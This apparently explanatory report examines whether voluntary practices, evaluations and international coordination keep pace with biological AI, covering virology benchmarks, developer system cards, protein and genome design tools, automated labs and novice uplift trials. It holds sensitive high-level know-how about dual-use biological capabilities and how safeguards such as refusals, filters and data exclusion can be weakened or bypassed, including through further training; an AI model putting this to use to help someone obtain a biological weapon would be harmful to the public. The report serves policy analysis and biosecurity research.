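# Can voluntary safety practices, evaluations and international coordination keep pace with biological AI?

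## What would it mean for governance to keep pace with biological AI?

Biological AI is artificial intelligence applied to biology. It answers laboratory questions, analyses genetic data, predicts the shapes of proteins and designs new proteins or whole genomes. Researchers use it to look for drugs, vaccines and better industrial enzymes. Some of the same abilities could help someone make a toxin or a disease agent, so AI companies, outside testers and governments have started to put checks on them. Most are new, and most are voluntary. In March 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published Nikki Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*. "AIxBio" is NTI's shorthand for the overlap between AI and the life sciences. Teran judged that the next 18 months would probably decide whether the checks could keep pace with the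 technology.

Governance can keep pace with biological AI in some ways but not others. A timely rule may apply to almost nobody, and a test may cover every leading model but measure something unimportant. Whether governance keeps pace also depends on which AI systems are considered.

### Three kinds of system

*Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a study of biological risk from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists at least five categories of AI system with both beneficial and harmful uses in biology. These categories fall into three groups when sorted by who controls the system and how.

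Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They learn from enormous amounts of text and other data, and most people use them by typing a question. A biologist with a published procedure for one organism might ask how to adapt it to another, and the model can find the relevant papers and suggest what to change. The question and answer usually pass through the company's computers, so the company can refuse a request or close an account.

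Biological AI tools are specialised models that learn mainly from biological data and typically return a structure or a sequence instead of prose. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its building blocks. Drug designers use these shapes to work out where a medicine might attach. Many biological AI tools come from university groups, and many are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Developers cannot recall them once they are released.

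The remaining kind is the agent, a language model with a memory and tools that can work through many steps towards a goal. Some agents now operate biological AI tools and laboratory robots. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting the model to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein more cheaply, using the working parts of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed a batch of experiments, robots ran them and measured the results, and the model used the data to plan the next batch. According to R&D World, a trade publication, this went on for six months and 36,000 experiments, with little human intervention. The protein was a harmless fluorescent one that laboratories use as a standard, and the cost of making it fell by 40%, to $422 a gram.

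However, the experts Teran interviewed for the next paper in the series, *AIxBio Horizon Scan: Spring 2026*, described automated laboratories of this sort as "monomodular", meaning that they are good at one workflow but can't switch between tasks as a human researcher does.

### Dual-use, uplift and the distance from a design to an organism

Tools for designing protein binders, which are molecules that latch on to a chosen protein, are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A binder can block a protein that causes disease, but someone could also use the same design skills to disrupt a healthy process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that dual-use makes it hard for policymakers to restrict harmful uses without hampering legitimate research.

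Uplift is how much better a person does a task with AI than with other available means, such as the internet or a textbook. A model may discuss a sensitive subject at length and provide no uplift if an ordinary search would have served as well. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue that a lone novice, an organised group and a state laboratory each gain something different, and that studies should report the groups separately. Uplift is hard to measure because a realistic experiment on weapons work could itself break national law or a treaty. Researchers therefore often test harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and use the results to infer the uplift for weapons work.

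A design on a computer is also far from being an organism. Biologists describe their work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) identifies building as the point where digital output becomes physical. Chan and colleagues list six successive achievements, none of which guarantees the next: predicting what a protein does, improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, writing a whole genome, constructing an organism that lives, and producing one that is hazardous.

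The most advanced publicly documented work so far involves viruses that infect only bacteria. As Kovac reported in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* (2026), scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, used AI to write nearly 300 genomes based on one small, well-known virus of this type. Sixteen worked in the lab. The aim was medical, since such viruses can kill bacteria that antibiotics no longer stop. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no published case of anyone designing a new human pathogen with AI and then showing in a lab that it worked. They also think the barriers to turning a design into something physical are getting lower.

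The distance is useful for governance because it offers more than one place to intervene. A developer can put a safeguard on the model. A company that manufactures custom DNA can check customers' orders before making the sequences, which is called synthesis screening. A laboratory can control who uses its equipment, though that gets harder once software is planning the experiments.

### Who does the governing

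NTI's statement names three strands of governance: what companies do voluntarily, evaluations, and coordination between states.

Company practice covers developers' promises and safeguards. The main actors are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safeguards include refusals, automated filters and managed access, which gives riskier capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. Many developers also publish safety frameworks, policies that link levels of capability to required safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025. Teran noted in March 2026 that the large companies' biological safeguards were optional and that the industry had no universal standard for what to restrict.

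Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Developers run most of them on their own models before release. Others are run by outside groups, such as SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models on practical virology, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The methods range from benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions) to trials in which volunteers attempt a task with and without AI. An evaluation has an effect only if someone has committed to act on the result.

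International coordination is less developed than voluntary safety practices or evaluations. The 1975 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but, as Asia Times points out, has no provisions for AI. Other efforts include summits, shared scientific assessments and talks between experts. Teran describes unofficial meetings between American and Chinese specialists as an effective channel at a time when rivalry makes official cooperation difficult.

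The list omits national law, which is odd because a legislature is best placed to make a voluntary practice compulsory. Teran seems to have noticed the omission, since a companion article, *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, repeats the statement but replaces international coordination with "national and international governance frameworks". The article is also worded more softly, saying that the next 18 months "may determine" the outcome, while the paper says they are likely to "prove pivotal".

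### The 18-month statement

Teran, who runs the firm Emerging Technology Solutions, wrote the paper as the first of a series that NTI plans to publish every six months. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* page, the author reads the published literature, company disclosures and model evaluations, and consults roughly 10 to 20 experts. A working group of the AIxBio Global Forum, an international body for which NTI produces the scans, then comments on the draft. For the first scan, Teran spoke to 21 people from universities, industry and policy in late 2025.

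The paper's predictions for the following 6 to 18 months were fairly specific:

- Agents would get much better at using biological software, above all for processing data. Agents that design new proteins or organisms might lag behind.
- Automated laboratories run partly by language models would spread, with fully unattended rooms as the direction of travel.
- A second wave of protein and genome models would produce designs that need less testing in the wet lab.
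- Tools for designing protein binders would reach more users.
- "Closed-loop" systems would appear, in which software designs, tests and refines a molecule over and over without waiting for a person.
- Commercial biological AI tools would become easier to operate in plain language.

Several of these would weaken a safeguard that nobody had to design, which is that a trained scientist at the bench may notice when work looks dangerous. An unattended laboratory has no such person, so its builders would have to design a check.

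The paper does not attach a probability to the 18-month claim, derive the figure from a model, or define what would count as having kept pace. The figure matches the outer edge of the near-term predictions, so it probably means that governance needs to be ready for those capabilities by the time they are expected. The experts also disagreed. Some expected the big AI companies to continue responsible practices voluntarily, while others were markedly pessimistic about any safety requirement surviving political change and international competition. NTI also has its own position, having campaigned for years for compulsory synthesis screening. None of this makes the judgement wrong. It is an informed group's view of when the pressure will be greatest, and it is more useful as a date for checking whether governance has kept pace than as a forecast to be scored.

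Counted from publication, the period ends in September 2027, with its halfway point in December 2026. If it is counted from the interviews instead, it ends in the spring or early summer of 2027. In a spring scan, Teran judged that events were largely following the expected course, with capability still ahead of governance. Because Teran also made the forecast, this judgment needs to be checked against other evidence.

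### Four tests for keeping pace

The vagueness of the phrase is curable. A measure keeps pace to the extent that it does well on coverage, timing, validity and force.

*Coverage* is the share of capable systems that a measure reaches, and it depends on what is counted. Twelve companies with safety frameworks may be a respectable share of the firms that build frontier models, but twelve is a small number beside the 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools, from 76 countries, in a survey that Chan and colleagues cite. Neither total is quite right, because most of those tools could do little harm and a few systems could do a great deal. Coverage should be measured across the systems with worrying capabilities, including the open-weight ones.

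*Timing* is whether the measure arrives before the capability it is meant to govern. Teran reports that OpenAI was releasing new models in its GPT-5 family roughly every six weeks in the spring of 2026. At that rate, about 13 models would be released in eighteen months, eight or nine in the year it might take to pass a law, and about four between issues of NTI's six-monthly scan. Teran closed the research for the spring scan on 1 April 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model later that month, and the published version needed an extra section to cover them. Scientific journals are slower still. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* notes that the study of AI-designed viruses published in *Science* in August 2026 had been public as a preprint since September 2025.

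The calculation covers only one product line at one company and assumes that the spring's pace continues. Most releases probably change little in biology, but nobody can say beforehand which of the 13 will matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Rules made early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

*Validity* means that a measure has a real connection to risk. An evaluation is valid if its results track the danger. A model can score well on written virology questions without helping anyone succeed at a laboratory bench, and the same report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. A safeguard is valid if it lowers the danger, which is harder to show than that the safeguard exists. Several of Teran's experts also complained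 that the field had produced many measurements before anyone had settled how much risk was acceptable, so a worrying score did not lead to any particular decision.

*Force* is what happens when someone stops complying, which might be a fine, a lost contract, bad press or nothing. It is easy to overlook while everyone behaves well, as the case of the AI-designed viruses shows. The scientists chose to use models whose developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The precaution did well on timing, since it was in place before anyone used the models. Its validity is less certain. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, called it commendable but warned that further training could partly undo it. Its coverage extends only to developers who choose to do the same. It has no force, because it was voluntary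 and a developer who skips it next time breaks no promise and faces no penalty. Toby Webster, of the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio, told Scientific American that the field was "running on a lot of goodwill". A statute can also lack force if no agency has the staff or the legal power to inspect.

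## How fast are biological AI capabilities advancing?

The pace depends on the task. Frontier models now outscore specialists on written questions about laboratory virology, and during 2026 they kept improving at computer-based biology, such as analysing data and running design software. They made less progress at predicting how an unfamiliar protein or virus will behave. Laboratory robots directed by a model can run tens of thousands of experiments, but usually of only one kind.

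### Virology questions

OpenAI, Anthropic and SecureBio report scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a SecureBio benchmark of 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 attempts, and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000.

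Much of the test concerns tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up in the lab and seldom write down. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential but left out overtly hazardous material. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. The strict marking probably explains part of the low score.

The 2026 models did much better. The scores below come from SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 and from the safety reports that developers publish with new models (system cards), including OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

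| Model | Month (2026) | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 57.4% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 56% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 53.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 57.8% | OpenAI |

Anthropic's score jumped in the spring from the 48.3% of its earlier Claude Opus 4.6. After that the top score barely moved, from 57.4% in April to 57.8% in September. The testers' set-ups differ, so small gaps between companies mean little. The scores alone don't show whether models have stopped getting better at practical virology or whether the remaining questions are ambiguous or have disputed answers.

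Later models also can't rank any higher against the experts, because GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. It was the second model SecureBio had seen do so, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk.

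Newer models don't always score higher, even on hard questions. SecureBio's World-Class Bio benchmark has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of experts have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6% on it, about nine percentage points higher than GPT-5.5, but the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6%.

### Combining the tests, and the trouble with refusals

Scores on a single benchmark can stop rising while models improve at other tasks, so SecureBio also publishes the Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the index as one score that combines a model's results on several benchmarks, which cover skills from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI.

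The method comes from educational testing. It assumes that each model has one underlying ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The method can therefore compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, and a benchmark on which every recent model scores very highly has little effect on how those models rank.

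The index has risen clearly across successive generations of models. But its units have no natural meaning, so a ten-point rise doesn't show how much more dangerous a model has become. A single number also doesn't show which skills improved. A developer could raise the index by improving a model's ability to write robot code while its ability to troubleshoot laboratory work stayed the same.

Some newer models score below older ones in the same family. SecureBio attributes this to safeguards, because a model that refuses a risky question earns no marks for it. Models are still improving on the questions they do answer.

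A model can score below or above experts on the same test depending on how its refusals are counted. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with an expert baseline of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% when OpenAI marked refusals as wrong and 90% when it counted them as successes. Leaving out the refused questions would give about 86%. OpenAI uses the 90% figure as a cautious upper bound, and it attributes some of the large changes in Astra's scores mostly to safety training.

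SecureBio often leaves refusals out of its scores, so a score may reflect only a few unrepresentative questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a SecureBio test on human pathogens and did very well on the rest, but nobody knows whether the questions it answered were typical.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic and OpenAI each distinguish two levels of biological danger. At the lower level, a model could meaningfully help someone with limited training make a known biological weapon. At the upper level, it could help develop a new one, for example by providing expertise that few people have. By the companies' own assessments, their leading models of 2026 have reached the lower level but not the upper one.

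Anthropic's judgements changed during the year. In April, it asked more than a dozen specialists to rate Claude Mythos Preview on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts were impressed by its knowledge of the published literature but found that it tended to propose over-complicated plans, stated speculation too confidently and rarely challenged bad premises.

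In June, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as near the upper threshold. (The public version, with stronger safeguards, is called Claude Fable 5.) The strongest evidence came from an exercise in planning how to defend a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Anthropic formed six two-person teams, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on three teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

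The result is striking, but the evidence is thin. Only six teams took part, and all of them had the model, so the exercise can't separate the model's contribution from the teams' skill. The time saved is an estimate, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the upper threshold mainly because it rarely produced new ideas and had poor strategic judgement. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and continued with the plan anyway.

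A narrower test gives a firmer comparison with people. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences scored on an unnamed property. The task was to predict the scores of other sequences and design new high-scoring ones. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology have tried it. On average, Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of them on both parts, though it didn't beat the best person on either. Mythos 5 was about as good at design, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design. When Anthropic gave it graded reports from earlier attempts, it improved on most measures, which suggests that it could make good use of laboratory results.

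OpenAI's tests of biological design show slower progress. The company introduced three new tests for GPT-6 Astra and kept one older test, all based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra fell short on all four. For each test, the table gives the better result from the standard model and a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trains not to refuse.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
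|---|---|---|
| Predict whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predict the results of a laboratory screen of virus–host interactions | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict mutations in an evolving virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Scores on the gene-therapy task did not measurably improve across three major releases between April and September. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529 and Astra 0.528, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Astra did score higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.30 on the human-protein task. The thresholds are approximate, since OpenAI set the three new ones partly by surveying 14 outside experts and said choosing them was difficult.

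Models advanced faster on work involving software. SecureBio asks agents to rebuild published biological AI models from the papers describing them. On six shared tasks, a helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%. In July, OpenAI had reported 85% for a version of GPT-5.6 without refusals, so comparing that figure with Astra's September result would suggest a slight decline. Astra was also the first model SecureBio tested that could generate usable protein designs within the time and computing limits.

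In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The following month, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 still fell short of the upper threshold. It was more definite that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach that threshold.

### What a high score leaves out

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the practices of eight AI companies and found that models rapidly max out public benchmarks, with uncertain implications for biological risk. Part of the uncertainty comes from how models are compared with humans. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model beat the median PhD biologist on every task, but every task also required programming, where the biologists fell behind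 most consistently. The models may therefore have scored higher without knowing more biology.

Scoring can also distort a trend. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, compared with 0.81 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the answers and found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter ones and skipped small steps that earned marks. The company did not think Mythos 5 was less capable.

The scores may understate or overstate what people can do with the models. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompting, more computing time or further training might improve them. Anthropic expects models to do worse in everyday use than on well-defined tests, and has found that their scientific performance drops quickly when the user steers them badly. Both could be right, since skilled users may get better results than the tests suggest and beginners may get worse ones.

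Testers usually switch off some safeguards or use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so scores measure what the model can do rather than what a member of the public can get from it. Most biology benchmarks also test only tasks done on a computer. SecureBio says its DNA tasks cover a narrow slice of what an attacker would need, and that the results do not show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop. Testing whether it has requires experiments with people working in a laboratory.

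### Protein and genome tools

The year's most vivid result came from a specialised tool. Evo, the Arc Institute's genome model, writes DNA much as a language model writes text. It produced 302 designs for a virus that infects only bacteria, and Teran counts 16 of them as viable. The researchers gave Evo extra training, prompts and filters specific to that virus, so the result shows what experts can do with a small, well-studied genome, not that the model can write a working genome for any organism on request.

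Protein design is further along. In December 2025 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3, which combines abilities that used to require separate programs and works at the level of individual atoms. Teran reports that it is about ten times faster than its predecessor, and anyone can download it. In separate work published in early 2026, researchers used RFdiffusion to design proteins that bind their targets about as tightly as antibody medicines do. The experts Teran interviewed for the spring scan still saw the period as one of refinement, not fundamental change.

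Competitors have also been quick to match new AI tools. Boltz-1, an open-source competitor to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, appeared six months after it with comparable abilities, and its developers used a quarter of the computing power. Among general-purpose models, closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. If these gaps are typical, a safeguard that depends on one company controlling a tool may work for less than a year before someone releases an equivalent tool without the safeguard.

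The next AlphaFold may be harder to copy, though. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, attributes much of the improvement in its new drug-design system to private data and methods. Boltz has agreed to train models on Pfizer's data. Independent researchers can't repeat that training without the data, or test the resulting models if the companies keep them in-house. Published results may therefore understate how good the best tools are.

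The clearest weakness of the published tools is prediction outside their training data. EVEREST, a benchmark of how well models predict the effects of mutations in viruses, found that tools built for viruses generally beat large general ones such as Evo 2, the successor to Evo. The general models were tested without extra training on viral sequences, however, so a determined user may get better results from them. A November 2025 study in *Nature Communications* found that, outside virology, general DNA models were also worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene will be.

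More computing power alone won't fix this if the right measurements don't exist. Biologists have studied a few organisms and common proteins thoroughly and most of life hardly at all. Laboratories also record their results in different ways and under different conditions, so the results are hard to combine. Teran notes that the shortage is worst for rare cases, which matter most for both breakthroughs and misuse. The experts disagreed about how much these data problems will slow progress. One argued in the winter scan that the field already has enough data and needs "something smart enough to connect the dots", while others thought the existing data was too messy and incomplete for transformative leaps.

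### Laboratories that run themselves

The 36,000 experiments that GPT-5 ran with Ginkgo Bioworks amount to about 200 a day for six months, a pace no person at a bench could sustain. Some facilities make and test hundreds of thousands of AI-generated molecules a week. But GPT-5 was varying the recipe for one protein in a system already set up to make it, which fits the description of such laboratories as "monomodular".

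SecureBio ran a smaller test, closer to ordinary laboratory work. In June 2025 its researchers asked an OpenAI model, o4-mini, to write the code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. The task, joining pieces of DNA, was routine. They ran the experiment three times, and it worked every time. The model could replace the programmer, but it still needed a human assistant in the room to give it the kit's instructions, tell it where the materials were, send it photographs of the robot's work surface and pass error messages back to it.

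According to Teran, even advanced automated laboratories typically need an operator's physical help, and robotic systems are not yet widespread. Language models make the robots easier to program, so small laboratories have one less reason not to buy them, but the models don't enable a robot built to move liquids to do anything else.

### The winter predictions a year later

Teran interviewed experts for the winter scan in late 2025, so its predictions for the following 6 to 18 months can now be checked against about a year of events.

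The prediction that agents would get better at using biological software has held up best. By the spring, general coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made biological programs easier to use than the dedicated scientific agents of mid-2025 had. Some experts also saw a pause in connecting language models to outside biological tools, perhaps because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious. The pause was short, and on 16 April OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a biology model with links to more than 50 scientific tools and databases, to approved organisations. GPT-Rosalind beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in one biology benchmark, a modest margin for a specialised model.

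Teran expected agents that design proteins to lag behind those that process data. They do, but Astra's protein designs in September suggest that the gap is closing. The forecast that binder tools would spread was also right, given RFdiffusion3 and the growing number of companies that sell design services through a web page. The forecast about plain-language interfaces was right too.

Better protein and genome models did arrive, though the evidence that their designs need less laboratory testing is patchy. Progress on automation is harder to judge. The Ginkgo project was a closed loop of the kind Teran predicted, but the spring scan found that laboratory automation had not produced the transformation some people expected, and fully unattended laboratories remain a goal.

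The spring scan's main text calls overall progress "steady, incremental", but the section added for the April releases, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, is headed "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities" (LLM stands for large language model). These descriptions are partly about different things, since the experts were talking mainly about specialised biological tools, while the most dramatic change in the added section was Mythos's ability to find security flaws in software. Mythos also had notable results in biology. On a new Anthropic benchmark of data-analysis problems, it solved 30% of those that a panel of experts could not solve.

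This episode shows the risk of basing governance timetables on expert interviews. The experts may have accurately described what they had seen, but their description was out of date within weeks.

The longer-range forecasts are also coming true unevenly. In the winter, Teran thought language models would likely match or exceed human experts at managing biological research within two to five years. By July, SecureBio had seen GPT-5.6 plan and carry out a long computational project while coordinating other agents, though with important limitations in judgement and communication. For computational work, part of that forecast has therefore come true early. Teran expects the most transformative change to be a biological model that designs molecules, has them tested automatically and retrains itself on the results in a continuous cycle. The spring scan places that two to five years away, or spring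 2028 at the earliest.

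## Does AI make untrained people better at laboratory biology?

AI makes untrained people considerably better at biology tasks done on a computer. For physical laboratory work, the only large trial published so far showed no clear benefit from mid-2025 models. But it was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, and developers have since released much stronger models.

### How an uplift trial works

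An uplift trial compares two groups of people who differ, as far as possible, only in whether they can use AI. Researchers recruit volunteers with similar experience and randomly assign them to the groups, so that the more talented or determined ones don't all end up in the same group. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can use the internet and AI models.

Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the researchers decide beforehand what counts as success. In a pre-registered trial, they also put that decision on record, so they can't later pick whichever measure gives the most dramatic result. Ideally, the people judging the results don't know which group produced them.

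Because the tasks are harmless stand-ins, the result applies to weapons work only to the extent that both need the same skills.

The best-known early trials involved no laboratory work. In 2024, RAND asked teams to write plans for a biological attack and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 in a similar exercise with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

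### The Active Site trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a real laboratory. Most of them work at Active Site, a US research non-profit. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

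The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. At the start these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added in August. The models ran without their automated safety filters, so the trial measured how much they could help rather than how much help their safeguards would have allowed.

Three of the study's five tasks, called "core" tasks, stood in for the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring liquids and an exercise in measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues chose unrelated, low-risk materials for the different tasks so that completing all five would not produce anything hazardous.

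Participants got a goal for each task but no method. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff trained them in safety but gave no technical help.

The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so. Active Site's plain-language summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports the success rates for individual tasks shown in the table.

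| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80% against 62.5%) and was significant. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people may have dropped out for reasons related to how much help they were getting. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, which increases the chance that at least one result looks significant by luck.

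The AI group made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, the share of people who got that far was higher in the AI group. They also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the pre-registered one. Still, the consistency across steps suggests that the models helped somewhat, at least in getting people started.

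Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and the heaviest users were not significantly more successful at growing cells than the others.

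### What the null result leaves open

The trial's null result settles little because so few people succeeded. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, but two more successes would have made it higher than the internet group's.

To find the range of true differences that fit these counts, Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which suits small numbers. It starts with a 95% interval for each group separately. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate between 2.0% and 12.6%, and five out of 76 with a rate between 2.8% and 14.5%. The method then combines the distances from each observed rate to the limits of its interval:

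- Upper limit: −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.8²) = +6.9 points
- Lower limit: −1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) = −9.9 points

The 7.4 in the upper limit is the distance from the AI group's 5.2% to the top of its interval, 12.6%, and the 3.8 is the distance from the internet group's 6.6% to the bottom of its interval, 2.8%. The lower limit uses the other end of each interval.

So access to AI might have cut the success rate by almost 10 points or raised it by almost 7, which would roughly double a rate of 6.6%. As a ratio, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the success rate with AI could be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to more than two and a half times that rate.

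With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to show uplift under the trial's significance test. Even ten successes, twice as many, would not have been a significant difference.

The trial does rule out some large effects. Hong and colleagues had planned it around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap of about 22 points. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) expected 12% and 27%, a gap of 15 points. Both gaps lie far outside the interval. But the panel also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial does not rule out. The panel clearly underestimated how hard the work would be, with or without AI, but it may have been right about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

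The ratio arguably matters more for security, since a doubling would mean twice as many capable people, however small the starting share. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The mid-2025 models fell well short of a fivefold effect on these tasks.

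### Why computer tasks give a different answer

Teran describes the results of early uplift studies as mixed, but considers the studies far more informative than ordinary benchmarks. Much of the difference between results comes from where the work takes place.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems, all done on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

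*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%. That is a large relative increase, but novices who get five questions in six wrong are not competent biologists. The criticism doesn't weaken the finding of uplift, though, because the interval stays far above 1.

There is less evidence from physical laboratory work. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot run at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States before the Active Site results appeared. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to make a small protein, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The results leaned towards the AI group, but ten people are too few to tell a real effect from chance.

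A novice can usually complete a computer task by copying the model's answer, but a laboratory task has to produce living cells or a working piece of DNA, so someone has to carry out the advice and notice when it is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks therefore overstate how much the models help novices. Experts write the questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a bad reply. The AI group had o3 from the first day. That model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an evaluation group whose researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors.

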